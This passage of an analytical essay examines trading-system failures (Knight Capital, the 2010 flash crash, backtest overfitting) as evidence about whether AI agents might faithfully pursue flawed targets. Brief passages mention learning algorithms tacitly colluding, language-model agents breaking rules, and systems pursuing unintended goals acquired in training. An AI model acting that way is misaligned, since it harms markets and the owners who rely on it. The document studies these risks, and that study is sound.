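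Another argument is that AI agents would improve on the traders they replace. A 2026 article in Advisor Perspectives mentions research suggesting that AI traders may act more rationally than people, which could make markets more efficient and dangerous bubbles less likely. The article contrasts this with other research on collusion and manipulation.

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, provide evidence for the hopeful side. They repeated a herding experiment in which 32 finance professionals had traded an imaginary asset. Each trader received a private hint about whether the asset's value was high or low, and saw what earlier traders had done. Traders herded if they ignored their hint to follow the others.

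A simple case shows why herding can be sensible. Suppose that high and low values are equally likely, the price stays fixed halfway between them, and each trader gets a hint that is right 70 percent of the time. Two traders have bought because they got "high" hints, and the third gets a "low" hint. The "low" hint cancels one of the "high" hints, leaving a 70 percent chance that the value is high. The third trader should therefore buy anyway, and so should everyone after, whatever hints they get. From then on, trades add no new information, and everyone may be following the same early mistake.

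Hansen and Lee gave the task to four language models. The models made rational decisions, meaning ones based on their private information, 61 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the version of the experiment. The professionals did so 46 to 51 percent of the time. The models ignored their own information because of earlier trades in 0 to 9 percent of decisions, compared with about 20 percent for people. When the models did this, they traded against the crowd.

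A profit-maximising trader should sometimes herd, so the study's "rational" choice isn't always the most profitable one. The models relied too much on their own hints, but they became more willing to follow others when the researchers gave them guidance on maximising profit. They also had some human-like habits, such as giving very few rational responses when a red signal meant that the value was probably high and a green one that it was probably low. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

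Hansen and Lee presented the work again in June 2026, at a conference on AI and systemic risk. The results are a reason to doubt that AI traders would copy the panics of human ones. But a trader that doesn't follow the crowd isn't necessarily good for the market. Goldstein (2026) described simulations for a European Central Bank forum in which learning algorithms achieved their goal of earning more by trading less aggressively against one another, while liquidity fell and prices became less informative.

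### What each view predicts

If the failures were ordinary faults, most of the results we find should count against reading them as a warning. Disappointing backtests should come from a statistical mistake that careful researchers can largely avoid, and language-model agents should break fewer rules as developers test and train them better. This view still allows that sound programs may have interacted in ways nobody planned, and that competition may weaken safeguards even as it removes bad strategies.

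Someone who thinks trading systems are a poor guide to language-model agents can accept almost any conclusion about Knight or backtests. They should expect that collusion among simple learning algorithms will be a poor predictor of what language models do. They should also expect that limits designed for software that only sends orders will work less well on agents that can act in many other ways, and that an agent's training and its interpretation of its owner's wishes will matter more than the bare instruction to make money. Their view would be weakened if language-model agents understood what their owners meant and still failed in much the same ways as the older programs.

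## Knight Capital and the 2010 flash crash: malfunction or faithful pursuit of a target?

To tell a malfunction from the faithful pursuit of a target, it helps to ask whether the harm would still have happened if the code had run exactly as designed. If not, the incident was a malfunction, and better engineering could have prevented it. If so, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in a target that left out something important.

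Here, a program works "as designed" if it does what its makers intended. Comparing its behaviour with its code would never reveal a malfunction, because a program with a bug still follows its code exactly. A trading failure supports a warning about misaligned agents only if the harm came from the program's pursuit of its target. Showing that the program worked as designed isn't enough, because its owner may have used it to cheat, or several sensible programs may have interacted badly.

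### Knight's router

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, describes its failure. The program at fault was a router called SMARS, which had no profit target of its own. It took a customer's order (the parent order) and sent smaller child orders to exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount.

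In 2003 Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg had used a running count of the shares traded to determine when to stop. In 2005 Knight moved that count to an earlier point in the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. From then on, if anything switched Power Peg on, it would keep sending orders after it had traded the required number of shares.

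Power Peg stayed off until 2012, when the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch a programme for retail investors' orders. Knight wrote new SMARS code to take part and reused a flag to activate it. The flag was a yes-or-no setting on each order that had once activated Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg in the same update, so that the flag could trigger only the new code. Staff began installing the update on July 27, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check, and nobody noticed.

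The programme started on August 1. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30, one of Knight's internal systems sent staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but this information never reached SMARS.

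Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but going over the limit didn't stop any orders. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. The technology team searched for the problem while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Flagged orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

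In 45 minutes, Knight's order router, SMARS, turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. Its trading also affected other traders. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

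### Why Knight was a malfunction

The harm would not have happened if the code had run as designed. Seven of Knight's servers received the same kind of order that morning and processed it properly, which is close to a controlled comparison. Even Power Peg, as originally built, would have stopped once it filled an order.

Knight's extra orders didn't raise profit or bring any customer's order closer to completion. The software didn't arrive at them by searching for a better score, and a more capable program with the same target would have had no reason to send them. This counts against the expectation that the software was following an incomplete instruction.

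There is some evidence, though fairly weak, that Knight as a firm may have pursued profit at the expense of safety, even if its software was not pursuing a proxy. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used test data to produce live price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC found that Knight responded with changes designed to stop that exact problem from recurring, without asking more broadly whether it could catch erroneous orders. That response is consistent with putting profit before safety, but careless organisations with no profit motive also fix problems too narrowly.

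Knight is much better evidence about oversight. The firm had nearly all the information it needed. The faulty function's name appeared in emails 89 minutes before the market opened, one part of the system had the correct count of filled orders, and managers could see the position growing. None of this was connected to anything that would stop the orders. The attempted repair also shows the danger of diagnosing a fast system while it runs, since people who don't yet know the cause can easily spread it. The staff could have disconnected the router without a diagnosis, but they had no clear guidance on when to do so.

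These lessons apply whether or not the cause is a bug. A trading system competently pursuing a bad target at 1,500 trades a second would leave its owners just as little time to respond. They would also have less evidence of a problem, because a program that works as intended may not produce any error messages.

The defect sat on Knight's servers for seven years without causing a loss because no order activated it, so the absence of losses was also misleading. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to exchanges.

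### The program that sold 9 percent of volume

The flash crash of May 6, 2010 is harder to classify. Rumours that Greece might default had made investors nervous, and US share prices fell by 3 percent during the morning. In the afternoon, Waddell & Reed, a mutual fund company in Kansas, set out to protect the shares it held against further falls by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* calls the order large but basically unremarkable for a firm that had made similar trades for decades.

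Staff of the SEC and of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures, investigated the crash together. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote their description of the execution algorithm that Waddell & Reed used. Its target was to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the trading volume over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". Events then moved quickly:

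| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts selling |
| About 2:42 | The E-mini's price begins to fall steeply |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange automatically pauses E-mini trading, with the price down about 5 percent in a few minutes and buy orders at less than 1 percent of their level that morning |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover |
| 2:51 | The program finishes selling |
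| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its price before the crash |

Trading in ordinary shares was even stranger. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent away from the securities' 2:40 prices. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent and recovered within four minutes.

Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 trading accounts by their behaviour to find out who had bought what the program sold. Some accounts bought and sold all day while holding very little at any moment. The researchers classed the 16 most active of these accounts as high-frequency traders and the rest, nearly 200, as market makers. Together, the two groups never held more than about 6,000 contracts net, while the program's order was to sell 75,000, so they could pass contracts along but other traders had to be willing to keep them.

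Much of the trading that afternoon consisted of these firms selling the same contracts to one another. A contract can change hands many times this way before it reaches a buyer who will hold it overnight. The CFTC's economists called this "hot potato volume", and the agency's chairman, Gary Gensler, compared it to a rally in tennis or ping-pong in a speech that Themis Trading quotes.

The high-frequency traders also seem to have done what their makers wanted. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders' buying and selling was related to price changes in the same way during the crash as in the three days before it. They kept their holdings small, as usual. Just before the pause, this meant quickly selling about 2,000 contracts they had bought minutes earlier, and the price fell further as they sold.

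### How volume stopped standing for liquidity

A share of recent volume is normally a sensible proxy for how much a trader can sell without moving the price much. More buyers usually means more trading, so the program sells more when there are more buyers. For example, if traders exchange 50,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells 4,500 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts among themselves and volume rises to 150,000, the program sells 13,500, even though no new buyer has come.

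The program's own sales add to the volume it reads. To see how much this could matter, let S be the number of contracts it sells in a minute, B the volume that would have occurred anyway, and k the number of times each contract it sells changes hands, counting the first sale. Then

S(next minute) = 0.09 × (B + k × S(this minute)).

With B at 50,000, the program's sales settle at just under 5,000 contracts a minute if each contract goes straight to a lasting buyer (k = 1), and at about 8,200 if each changes hands five times. If each changes hands twelve times, sales keep growing, because every contract sold leads the program to sell more than one extra contract in the next minute.

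This seems to combine the extremal and causal variants of Goodhart's law, because thin markets and the program's own selling each made volume a poor measure of liquidity.

The actual feedback was weaker than the equation allows. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in its first 13 minutes, or some 2,700 a minute, and the remaining 40,000 in about six minutes, or nearly 6,700 a minute. It did speed up as trading became busier, but it sold fastest after the pause, when the price was rising. Runaway selling by the program therefore can't fully explain the fall.

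The program still passes the test for working as designed, because it aimed for its share of volume, ignored the price as instructed and completed the order. The result was bad even for its owner. Bart Yueshen, a finance professor who studied the seller's trades with Albert Menkveld, estimates in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that Waddell & Reed lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by selling at poor prices.

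The algorithm did not need to be intelligent to do this. It followed a fixed rule and never searched for a better way to reach its target. A more capable one, told to sell at the best average price, would probably have slowed down when buyers disappeared. The flash crash is therefore a reasonable example of a system faithfully pursuing a poor proxy, but it is not evidence that more capability makes such a system more dangerous.

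### The exchange's defence of the seller

CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, denied that this order was to blame. In its response to the official report, it called the sales legitimate and consistent with market practice (CME Group, 2010). The 75,000 contracts were 1.3 percent of that day's E-mini volume. During the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the program accounted for less than 5 percent of sales, and it sold more than half its contracts while the market was rallying.

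The program could have been following its 9 percent target even though its share was 5 percent, because it based its sales on the previous minute's volume. Its share of current volume would drop whenever volume was rising quickly.

CME's argument also relies on volume, the measure that had stopped working. If most of the volume was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly, 5 percent of volume could be a much larger share of the selling that needed a lasting buyer. Kirilenko and colleagues found that in the minutes before the crash, sales by investors reducing their positions exceeded purchases by investors adding to theirs by about 30,000 contracts. The program had sold about 35,000 by the time of the pause, which makes it a major participant by that comparison. CME's point about the timing of the sales is stronger, because contracts the program sold during the recovery can't have caused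 the fall.

In another defence of the seller, Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the program only posted limit orders and waited for buyers, which would make it hard to accuse of pushing the price down. Menkveld and Yueshen obtained the seller's own data and found that half of its orders were limit orders and half were market orders.

### Whether the order was big enough

Many people doubted that Waddell & Reed's $4 billion sale could move such a large market by 5 percent. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, tested this with a formula they had fitted to about 400,000 large orders in US shares. In their formula, an order for a given percentage of a day's volume moves prices more in a busy market than in a quiet one, because the busy market's volume is made up of far more separate bets. The usual rule of thumb predicts that the sale would lower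 prices by 0.03 percent. Their formula predicts 0.61 percent, and the actual fall was 5.12 percent.

Speed may account for the rest. In earlier months, traders had taken five and six hours to carry out two orders of similar size, while this one took about 20 minutes, roughly fifteen times faster. If the temporary effect on the price grows in proportion to speed, the prediction rises to about 9 percent, which is more than enough. Kyle and Obizhaeva acknowledge that this part is speculative.

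If they are right, that supports the proxy reading, because the program sold so fast as a result of the target it was given. With an instruction that took account of price or time, it could have sold the same contracts over an afternoon. But the comparison with the slower orders is imperfect, because the market was unusually fragile on May 6 even before the program started selling.

### Navinder Sarao

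In April 2015, US authorities accused a London day trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash. According to FIA (2015), a futures industry association, they alleged that he had spoofed the E-mini market, using modified commercial software and manual orders to create a false impression of supply and demand. Greenberg Traurig (2016) reports that he pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. He received a year of home detention after helping the government identify other cheats. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) said only that his bogus trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

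The best study of Sarao's effect is *The Flash Crash* by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), who examined the order book to the millisecond, including orders that never traded. Prosecutors said that Sarao's program typically offered 600 contracts for sale at each of four prices some way above the best offer, or 2,400 contracts in all. To see how such orders affect prices, the researchers compared the balance of buy and sell orders with returns over the next five seconds, on 34 days in 2010 and 2011.

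Adding 2,400 contracts at those prices lowered the E-mini by at most 0.0135 basis points, where a basis point is a hundredth of a percent. The fall before the pause was about 500 basis points, some 37,000 times as large. The effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the day of the crash. Sell orders had also heavily outweighed buy orders on several other days in late April and early May, but no crash followed.

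This makes it very unlikely that Sarao caused the crash in the way the government alleged. Aldrich and colleagues can't rule out that some trading programs watched those distant orders and left the market because of them. In that case a different proxy would still have failed, because those programs would have treated posted orders as a sign of real intentions to sell, and Sarao would have exploited this. His own software did what he wanted, so the harm it did came from ordinary human misconduct.

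### A market in many pieces

Traders can bet on the S&P 500 with the E-mini, a futures contract traded in Chicago, or with SPY, a fund that holds the index's shares and trades on stock exchanges. Arbitrage normally keeps the two prices close together. If the E-mini is cheaper, traders buy it and sell SPY, so a seller in Chicago is in effect selling to buyers in the stock market.

*The flash crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) found that this arbitrage broke down about a minute before the pause. The program then depended on whatever buyers remained in Chicago. At the widest gap, someone could have bought the E-mini for over 1 percent less than buyers were offering for SPY. Menkveld and Yueshen describe their evidence as suggestive. A study summarised by the CFA Institute likewise found that the division of trading among many venues helps explain the most extreme price moves in the crash.

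The reason the arbitrage stopped matters, because part of the crash would count as a malfunction if a technical failure had cut the markets off from one another. A simple break in communications looks unlikely. Aldrich and colleagues found that orders for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange kept responding to price changes in Chicago within about 8 thousandths of a second until the pause. They suggest that some arbitrage firms had reached their limits on how much they could hold, at least in the minutes after the pause. If so, those limits would have been working as designed.

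They also found that public reports of SPY trades fell further and further behind, starting at about the time prices began to plunge. Prices began to recover soon after the delay reached 90 seconds, when the system started to label those trades as late. Traders who noticed stale prices may sensibly have stopped buying. But a rush of trading can itself cause delays, and the researchers call these observations preliminary.

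Fragmentation is consistent with the proxy reading, because it adds another reason why volume in Chicago was a poor guide to how much investors would buy. But it makes the sell program less important, since the same instruction might have done little damage in a market that stayed connected.

### How much of the proxy reading survives

The proxy reading is right about Waddell & Reed's algorithm but only partly right about the crash. The algorithm kept pursuing its target after that target stopped tracking what its owner needed. Aldrich and colleagues agree with the official report that a large, badly timed order in an already unsettled market is enough to explain what happened, and their simulation can produce a crash of this kind without any bad news. But the simulation shows only that this explanation is possible, and others may be too. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner at the time, concluded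 in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit". Yueshen wrote years later that the true cause was still not understood.

The flash crash is better evidence about how trading programs interact than about any single program's target. The sell program, the fast traders and probably the arbitrage firms all followed rules that made sense to their owners. Testing each program alone would have revealed little of the danger, because the sell program's instruction was harmful only when other traders behaved as they did that afternoon.

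### The same test on other incidents

Knight's loss of $7.5 million in October 2011 was another malfunction. Its desk was supposed to stop using test data when a weekend test ended, but it kept using that data to generate quotes. With live data, the quotes would have been normal.

If portfolio insurance contributed to the crash of October 1987, the harm came from formulas working as designed rather than from a malfunction. Many institutions used these formulas to limit their losses by selling index futures as prices fell. Kyle and Obizhaeva put the insurers' sales at about two thirds of a normal day's trading. Their formula predicts that such sales would lower prices by about 17 percent, compared with an actual fall of 32 percent. Two academics closely associated with portfolio insurance objected that the sales came to only 0.2 percent of the value of the US stock market. Each institution's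 target was to limit its own losses, which left out what would happen if many institutions sold at once. Market participants had discussed this danger before the crash, so people can keep using a target they know is flawed for as long as the target seems to work.

A short crash in 2013 is harder to classify. Hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House, and share prices plunged and then recovered. Programs that trade on headlines would have been working as designed if they sold in response. They used a post from a trusted account as a proxy for a real event, and the hackers exploited that. But people read the same post, and investigators would need to know who sold first to tell how much of the selling was automated.

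### Evidence that would settle a new case

Knight was easy to classify because regulators could compare the code the firm meant to install with the code on each server. The flash crash remains in dispute partly because no published study had all the information it needed. Kirilenko and colleagues knew which account made each trade but couldn't see orders that never traded. Aldrich and colleagues could see the orders but not who sent them, and they note that analysts have no access to the specifications of the trading algorithms active that day.

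For a new incident, investigators would want four things:

- the intended design, the version that actually ran, and any settings that people chose, such as the 9 percent
- a comparison between the two versions, either from another copy that ran at the same time or from replaying the incident's data through both
- complete records of orders, cancellations and trades, with the identity of each account
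- the system's score on its own target while it was doing the harm.

Scoring a program against its own target distinguishes a bad target from a failure to pursue it. Waddell & Reed's program did well on its measure while the market crashed. Knight's router failed to meet its target, because it should have stopped after filling 212 orders.

Investigators couldn't test a slower sell program by replaying the market, because other traders would have responded to it differently. They would have to model those responses, and people could dispute the model.

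The test is harder to apply when a system learns its own trading rule, because its makers never wrote down how it should behave. Investigators could instead ask whether the harmful behaviour raised the reward its makers chose. If it did, the target was at fault. If not, the system might have made an error, like the network that took a panda for a gibbon, or it might have been competently pursuing another goal it picked up in training, as in Brunnermeier's example of a system that comes to favour long-dated bonds. To find out which, investigators would need to run the system in new conditions and see whether its losses looked random or consistently followed from the same unintended goal.

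## Does a good record on past data show real skill?

People chose the rule that sold Waddell & Reed's futures, but systematic funds more often find their rules by testing many candidates on past data and keeping the best. Such a rule can run exactly as designed and still lose money, because its high score on that data may have been luck.

### The best of many backtests

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, show how little searching this takes. Imagine a researcher who tests N strategies with no skill, so that each has a true Sharpe ratio of zero. Over one year of data, each strategy's measured Sharpe ratio is roughly a random draw from a normal curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If the draws are independent, the expected value of the highest is about

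E[max] ≈ (1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e)).

Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Z⁻¹(p) is the number that a draw from the curve falls below with probability p. With y years of data, the expected maximum is smaller by a factor of √y because luck partly averages out.

| Unskilled strategies tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio over one year | Years of data that bring it down to 1 |
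|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 10.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 23.7 |

The approximation is slightly too high, and the exact values for the first three rows are about 1.54, 2.51 and 3.24. Few real funds sustain a Sharpe ratio of 2.5 for long, but a researcher who tests a hundred worthless ideas on a year of data should expect the best one to score about that.

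This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, so the earlier formula for discounting a noisy score applies. Suppose the true Sharpe ratios of a fund's candidates vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 (a variance of 0.25). One year of data adds an error with a variance of 1. A strategy that scores 2.5 then has an expected true Sharpe ratio of 2.5 × 0.25 / (0.25 + 1), or 0.5. If the same score came from ten years of data, the error variance would be 0.1 and the expected true ratio about 1.8.

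In this simple model, the fund should still pick the highest-scoring strategy, because no other has better expected future performance. The harm comes from expecting the strategy to do as well as its score. Bailey and colleagues suspect that most impressive backtests combine a valid idea with some overfitting, and they point out that an inflated score can lead the fund to use too much leverage. A mediocre strategy that would otherwise have been mildly disappointing can then ruin the fund.

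### How much data is enough

The last column of the table gives what Bailey and colleagues call the minimum backtest length. To keep the best of N unskilled strategies from reaching an expected Sharpe ratio of S, a researcher needs about (E[max]/S)² years of data, where E[max] is the best strategy's expected Sharpe ratio with one year of data. With five years of data, a researcher can try no more than 45 independent unskilled strategies before the best is expected to have a Sharpe ratio of 1. With two years, the limit is seven. A backtest can be longer than this minimum and still be overfitted.

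Noise can mislead even a researcher who tests a single idea. *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019) calculates that a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs 43 years of data before anyone can be 99.9 percent confident that its profits weren't due to chance.

Bailey and colleagues demonstrate the effect with 1,000 random daily prices, about four years' worth, that contained no pattern. They searched thousands of trading rules, each of which set a business day of the month to buy or sell, a number of days to hold, and a loss at which to get out. The best rule bought on the eleventh business day and held for four days. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.27, and by a standard test, there was less than a 1 percent chance that its true ratio was below zero.

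Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, offer a correction that allows for the number of trials and for returns that don't follow a normal curve. It starts from the score that the luckiest of N unskilled strategies should get, S₀, and asks how far the winner beat that:

DSR = Z( (S − S₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − a × S + (k − 1) × S² / 4) ).

S is the winner's Sharpe ratio per period, T is the number of periods, and Z converts the result into a probability. The skewness a is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and the kurtosis k is high when extreme returns are common. Both conditions lower the probability.

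In the random-price example, many of the rules overlapped, so there were far fewer independent trials than rules. If there were about 100 independent trials, then S₀ with four years of data is 2.53/√4, or about 1.27 a year. The winner did no better than that, so its deflated Sharpe ratio is about 50 percent, compared with 99 percent confidence from the ordinary test.

The correction requires an accurate count of the trials, which outsiders almost never get. Bailey and colleagues compare leaving out this count to an old fraud. An adviser emails 1,024 people, telling half of them that the market will rise next month and half that it will fall. Each month, the adviser drops everyone who got the wrong forecast and does the same with the rest. After ten months, one person has seen ten correct forecasts in a row and may hand over their savings. A fund manager who shows only the best backtest also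 hides the number of failed attempts, though usually without meaning to deceive anyone.

Investors who don't know the number of trials often halve the advertised Sharpe ratio. Harvey (2013) proposes a way to calculate the right discount instead. According to *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022), the percentage discount should be smaller for very high ratios, which are more likely to reflect real skill, than for modest ones.

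### What happened when strategies met new data

*All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) studied 888 trading algorithms written on Quantopian, a website for designing and testing them, each with at least six months of market data from after its creation. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5 percent of the variation in later performance. The gap between backtest and later results was larger for algorithms whose creators had run more backtests, as expected from overfitting.

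Over only six months, chance alone would keep any prediction weak. But the researchers trained a machine-learning model on many features of the backtests, such as volatility and the largest loss, and it explained 17 percent of the variation among algorithms it hadn't trained on. So the backtests contained useful information, but the number most people looked at captured little of it.

Professionals did better than this, but not well enough to justify their advertising. Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez compared backtests with live results for 215 rule-based strategies that 15 investment banks had sold to clients. LeCompte reports in *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* that the median Sharpe ratio was 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 in live use. *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) adds that only 18 of the 215 did better live than in the backtest, and 65 lost money relative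 to the risk-free rate. To check whether the 2008 financial crisis had caused the drop, the three researchers repeated the comparison using only three years on each side of the launch. The median fall was still 62 percent.

The backtests averaged 10.7 years. Over that period, choosing the best of about 300 independent and equally good variants would inflate its Sharpe ratio by about 0.9, which is roughly the size of the drop. A bank with a few researchers and a computer could easily try that many, so luck in the search could explain the whole drop, though this doesn't prove it did.

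The ratios of the most complex strategies fell by 30 percentage points more than those of the simplest. Each extra setting multiplies the number of versions a designer can try, so seven yes-or-no settings give 128. *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (2025) shows mathematically that adding signals or assets to a model can greatly inflate its score on past data, especially when the signals are weak, and that a longer history reduces the problem.

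Some of these strategies did have value. LeCompte's *Alternative Beta Live* describes a follow-up by Suhonen and Lennkh that found a Sharpe ratio of 0.88 for 349 live strategies from 2008 to 2017, but only 0.21 for those that traded shares. The 0.88 came with a return of just 0.8 percent a year, which implies very low volatility, so it probably describes a mixture of strategies whose ups and downs cancelled out.

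The largest study, *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026), covers 1,726 strategies that ten institutions marketed between 2009 and 2025, with every return scaled to the same volatility. The average return was 4.1 percent in the last year of the backtest and 1.0 percent in the first live year. Each extra percentage point of backtest return was associated with only 0.14 points more in live trading. Most of that advantage came from the type of strategy, since it shrank to 0.03 points when Liu measured live returns relative to similar strategies. Liu works for an asset manager that supplied the data. The true drop from backtest to live trading is probably larger than the study found, because the returns leave out trading costs.

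### Luck, competition and launching at the top

A strategy may do worse after its backtest because it never worked, or because it worked until other traders copied it. Only the first case is overfitting. In the second, the score was accurate when the researcher measured it, but traders then changed the market by competing for the same profit. This is closer to the causal form of Goodhart's law, and more careful statistics at the start would not have prevented it.

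McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, separated the two by timing. They took 97 company traits that academic studies had linked to future share returns. For each trait, they simulated buying the fifth of shares expected to do best and betting against the fifth expected to do worst. They then compared the returns from the years the original study covered, the years between the end of its data and its publication, and the years after publication.

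A lucky pattern should vanish as soon as the study's data end, whether or not anyone has read the study. Competition from traders should increase after publication and reduce returns further. The portfolios earned an average of 0.58 percent a month in the original data. Returns were 26 percent lower than that between the end of the data and publication, and 58 percent lower after publication. Some traders hear about research early, which may account for part of the first drop, so luck in the search for patterns can explain at most 26 percent. Publication explains at least the remaining 32 percentage points.

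Other findings support the role of competition. The returns declined more for portfolios of shares that were cheap and easy to trade, where copying the strategy costs least. Trading in the relevant shares also increased after publication.

*Why and how systematic strategies decay* gives overfitting a larger role. It finds that a study's year of publication explains 30 percent of the variation in how much Sharpe ratios fell, and that the fall grew by five percentage points with each later year. This fits both overfitting and copying by other traders, because over time researchers had faster computers to search for strategies and traders had more money to copy them. But the other important predictors, such as the number of operations needed to calculate the signal, concern overfitting.

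The balance between overfitting and competition is probably different for published research and private backtests. A participant on Quantopian's forum argued in *Avoiding Overfit Bias* that algorithms posted there failed on new data too abruptly for competition to be the cause. Rivals need time to notice a strategy and move money into it. The argument is sensible, but the post gives an impression of the forum without any measurements.

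Liu's data suggest that returns may also fall because banks launch a strategy just after its type has had an unusually good run. In the first year, returns fell by roughly 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points for strategies launched after the strongest conditions for their type, but improved by about 0.8 points for those launched after the weakest. This is only a pattern in averages, and when Liu compared strategies of the same type launched in the same year, the prior conditions had no significant effect on the fall in returns.

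If good runs tend to reverse, choosing the best backtest can be worse than choosing at random. Bailey and colleagues simulated strategies whose cumulative profits drift back towards a long-run average, and the ones with the best first half had the worst second half. In both Liu's data and the academic research, however, better past results go with somewhat better later results on average. Reversal therefore seems to be a danger in particular conditions, not the usual result of searching through backtests.

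### The defence of published research

*Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen, 2023) disputes the conclusion many people drew from work like this, that most published findings on share returns were false. The paper examines 153 factors, meaning traits such as a low price relative to a company's assets that seem to predict returns. It finds that 82.4 percent of factors give statistically significant returns when other researchers repeat the test, whereas an earlier study had found that only 35 percent did.

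A longer sample, some additional factors and different ways of building the portfolios first raise the rate to 55.6 percent. Leaving out factors that the original studies had never found significant then raises it to 61.3 percent. The largest increase, to 82.4 percent, comes from subtracting the return that each portfolio would earn merely for its exposure to the overall market, as economic theory recommends.

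A standard correction for testing many factors would lower the rate to 75.6 percent. The researchers instead use a Bayesian model, which starts by assuming that no factor has an effect and updates on all the evidence together. If several measures of cheapness work in many countries, each result makes the others more believable. With this model, the rate is again 82.4 percent, both in the US and across 93 countries. Adjusting for journals' preference for strong results lowers the US rate only to about 80 percent.

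In this model, a sensible reader would discount the original result and so expect some decline after publication. The actual decline was somewhat larger than the model predicted, so competition and overfitting could both have contributed.

The disagreement with Bailey and colleagues is partly about what a researcher knows. A researcher who knew how much true skill varied among the candidates could discount each score correctly without knowing how many candidates there were, as in the example where 2.5 became 0.5. But much of the evidence about how skill varies comes from the failed trials. Researchers who study share returns can see many factors that other people have studied, while an investor reading one bank's brochure can't see the strategies that the bank rejected.

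Luck also inflates results less when the data covers more years. The studies in McLean and Pontiff's sample used 27 years of returns on average. Over 27 years, the best of 1,000 unskilled strategies has an expected Sharpe ratio of 0.63, compared with 1.0 over the 10.7 years of a typical bank backtest. That may be much of the reason published findings lost about a quarter of their returns on new data while the banks' Sharpe ratios fell by nearly three quarters.

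So most of the published factors probably describe something real. Two of the defence's three authors work at AQR, an investment firm, but their data and code are public. A statistically significant return may still be too small to cover the cost of the trading it requires.

### When an accurate score still misleads

Even a score free of luck can be a poor measure of what an investor wants. Andrew Lo made this point in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (2001) with an imaginary fund called Capital Decimation Partners. The fund sold insurance against falls in the US stock market, using options that paid out only after a sizeable drop. In a simulation covering 1992 to 1999, it had a Sharpe ratio of about 1.9, twice that of the market, and lost money in only 6 of 96 months. The strategy required no skill, and a severe enough crash would have destroyed the fund.

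A simplified version shows why this can produce a high Sharpe ratio. Suppose a fund loses 60 percent in one month out of 500, and in the other months earns an average of 1 percent above the risk-free rate, with a standard deviation of 1 percent. Its annual Sharpe ratio, measured over months without a crash, is about 3.5. A ten-year backtest has a 79 percent chance of containing no crash, so most backtests would show a ratio close to that.

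But a calculation that includes the crash at its true frequency still gives a Sharpe ratio of about 1.05, more than twice the typical long-run ratio for stock markets. Even when it is accurate, the ratio also stays the same if the fund borrows, because leverage multiplies the fund's average return and its volatility equally. Yet the crash takes 90 percent of investors' money at a leverage of 1.5 and all of it at a leverage of 2.

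Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures*, looked for a score that managers couldn't raise by such means. For monthly returns r and a risk-free rate f, theirs is

Θ = 12/(1 − ρ) × ln( average of [(1 + r)/(1 + f)]^(1 − ρ) ),

where ρ stands for how much the investor dislikes risk. The power makes large losses count far more than they do in a standard deviation. With ρ at 3, the example fund scores about 5 percent a year without leverage and about minus 94 percent with a leverage of 1.5. At a leverage of 2, the score is infinitely bad.

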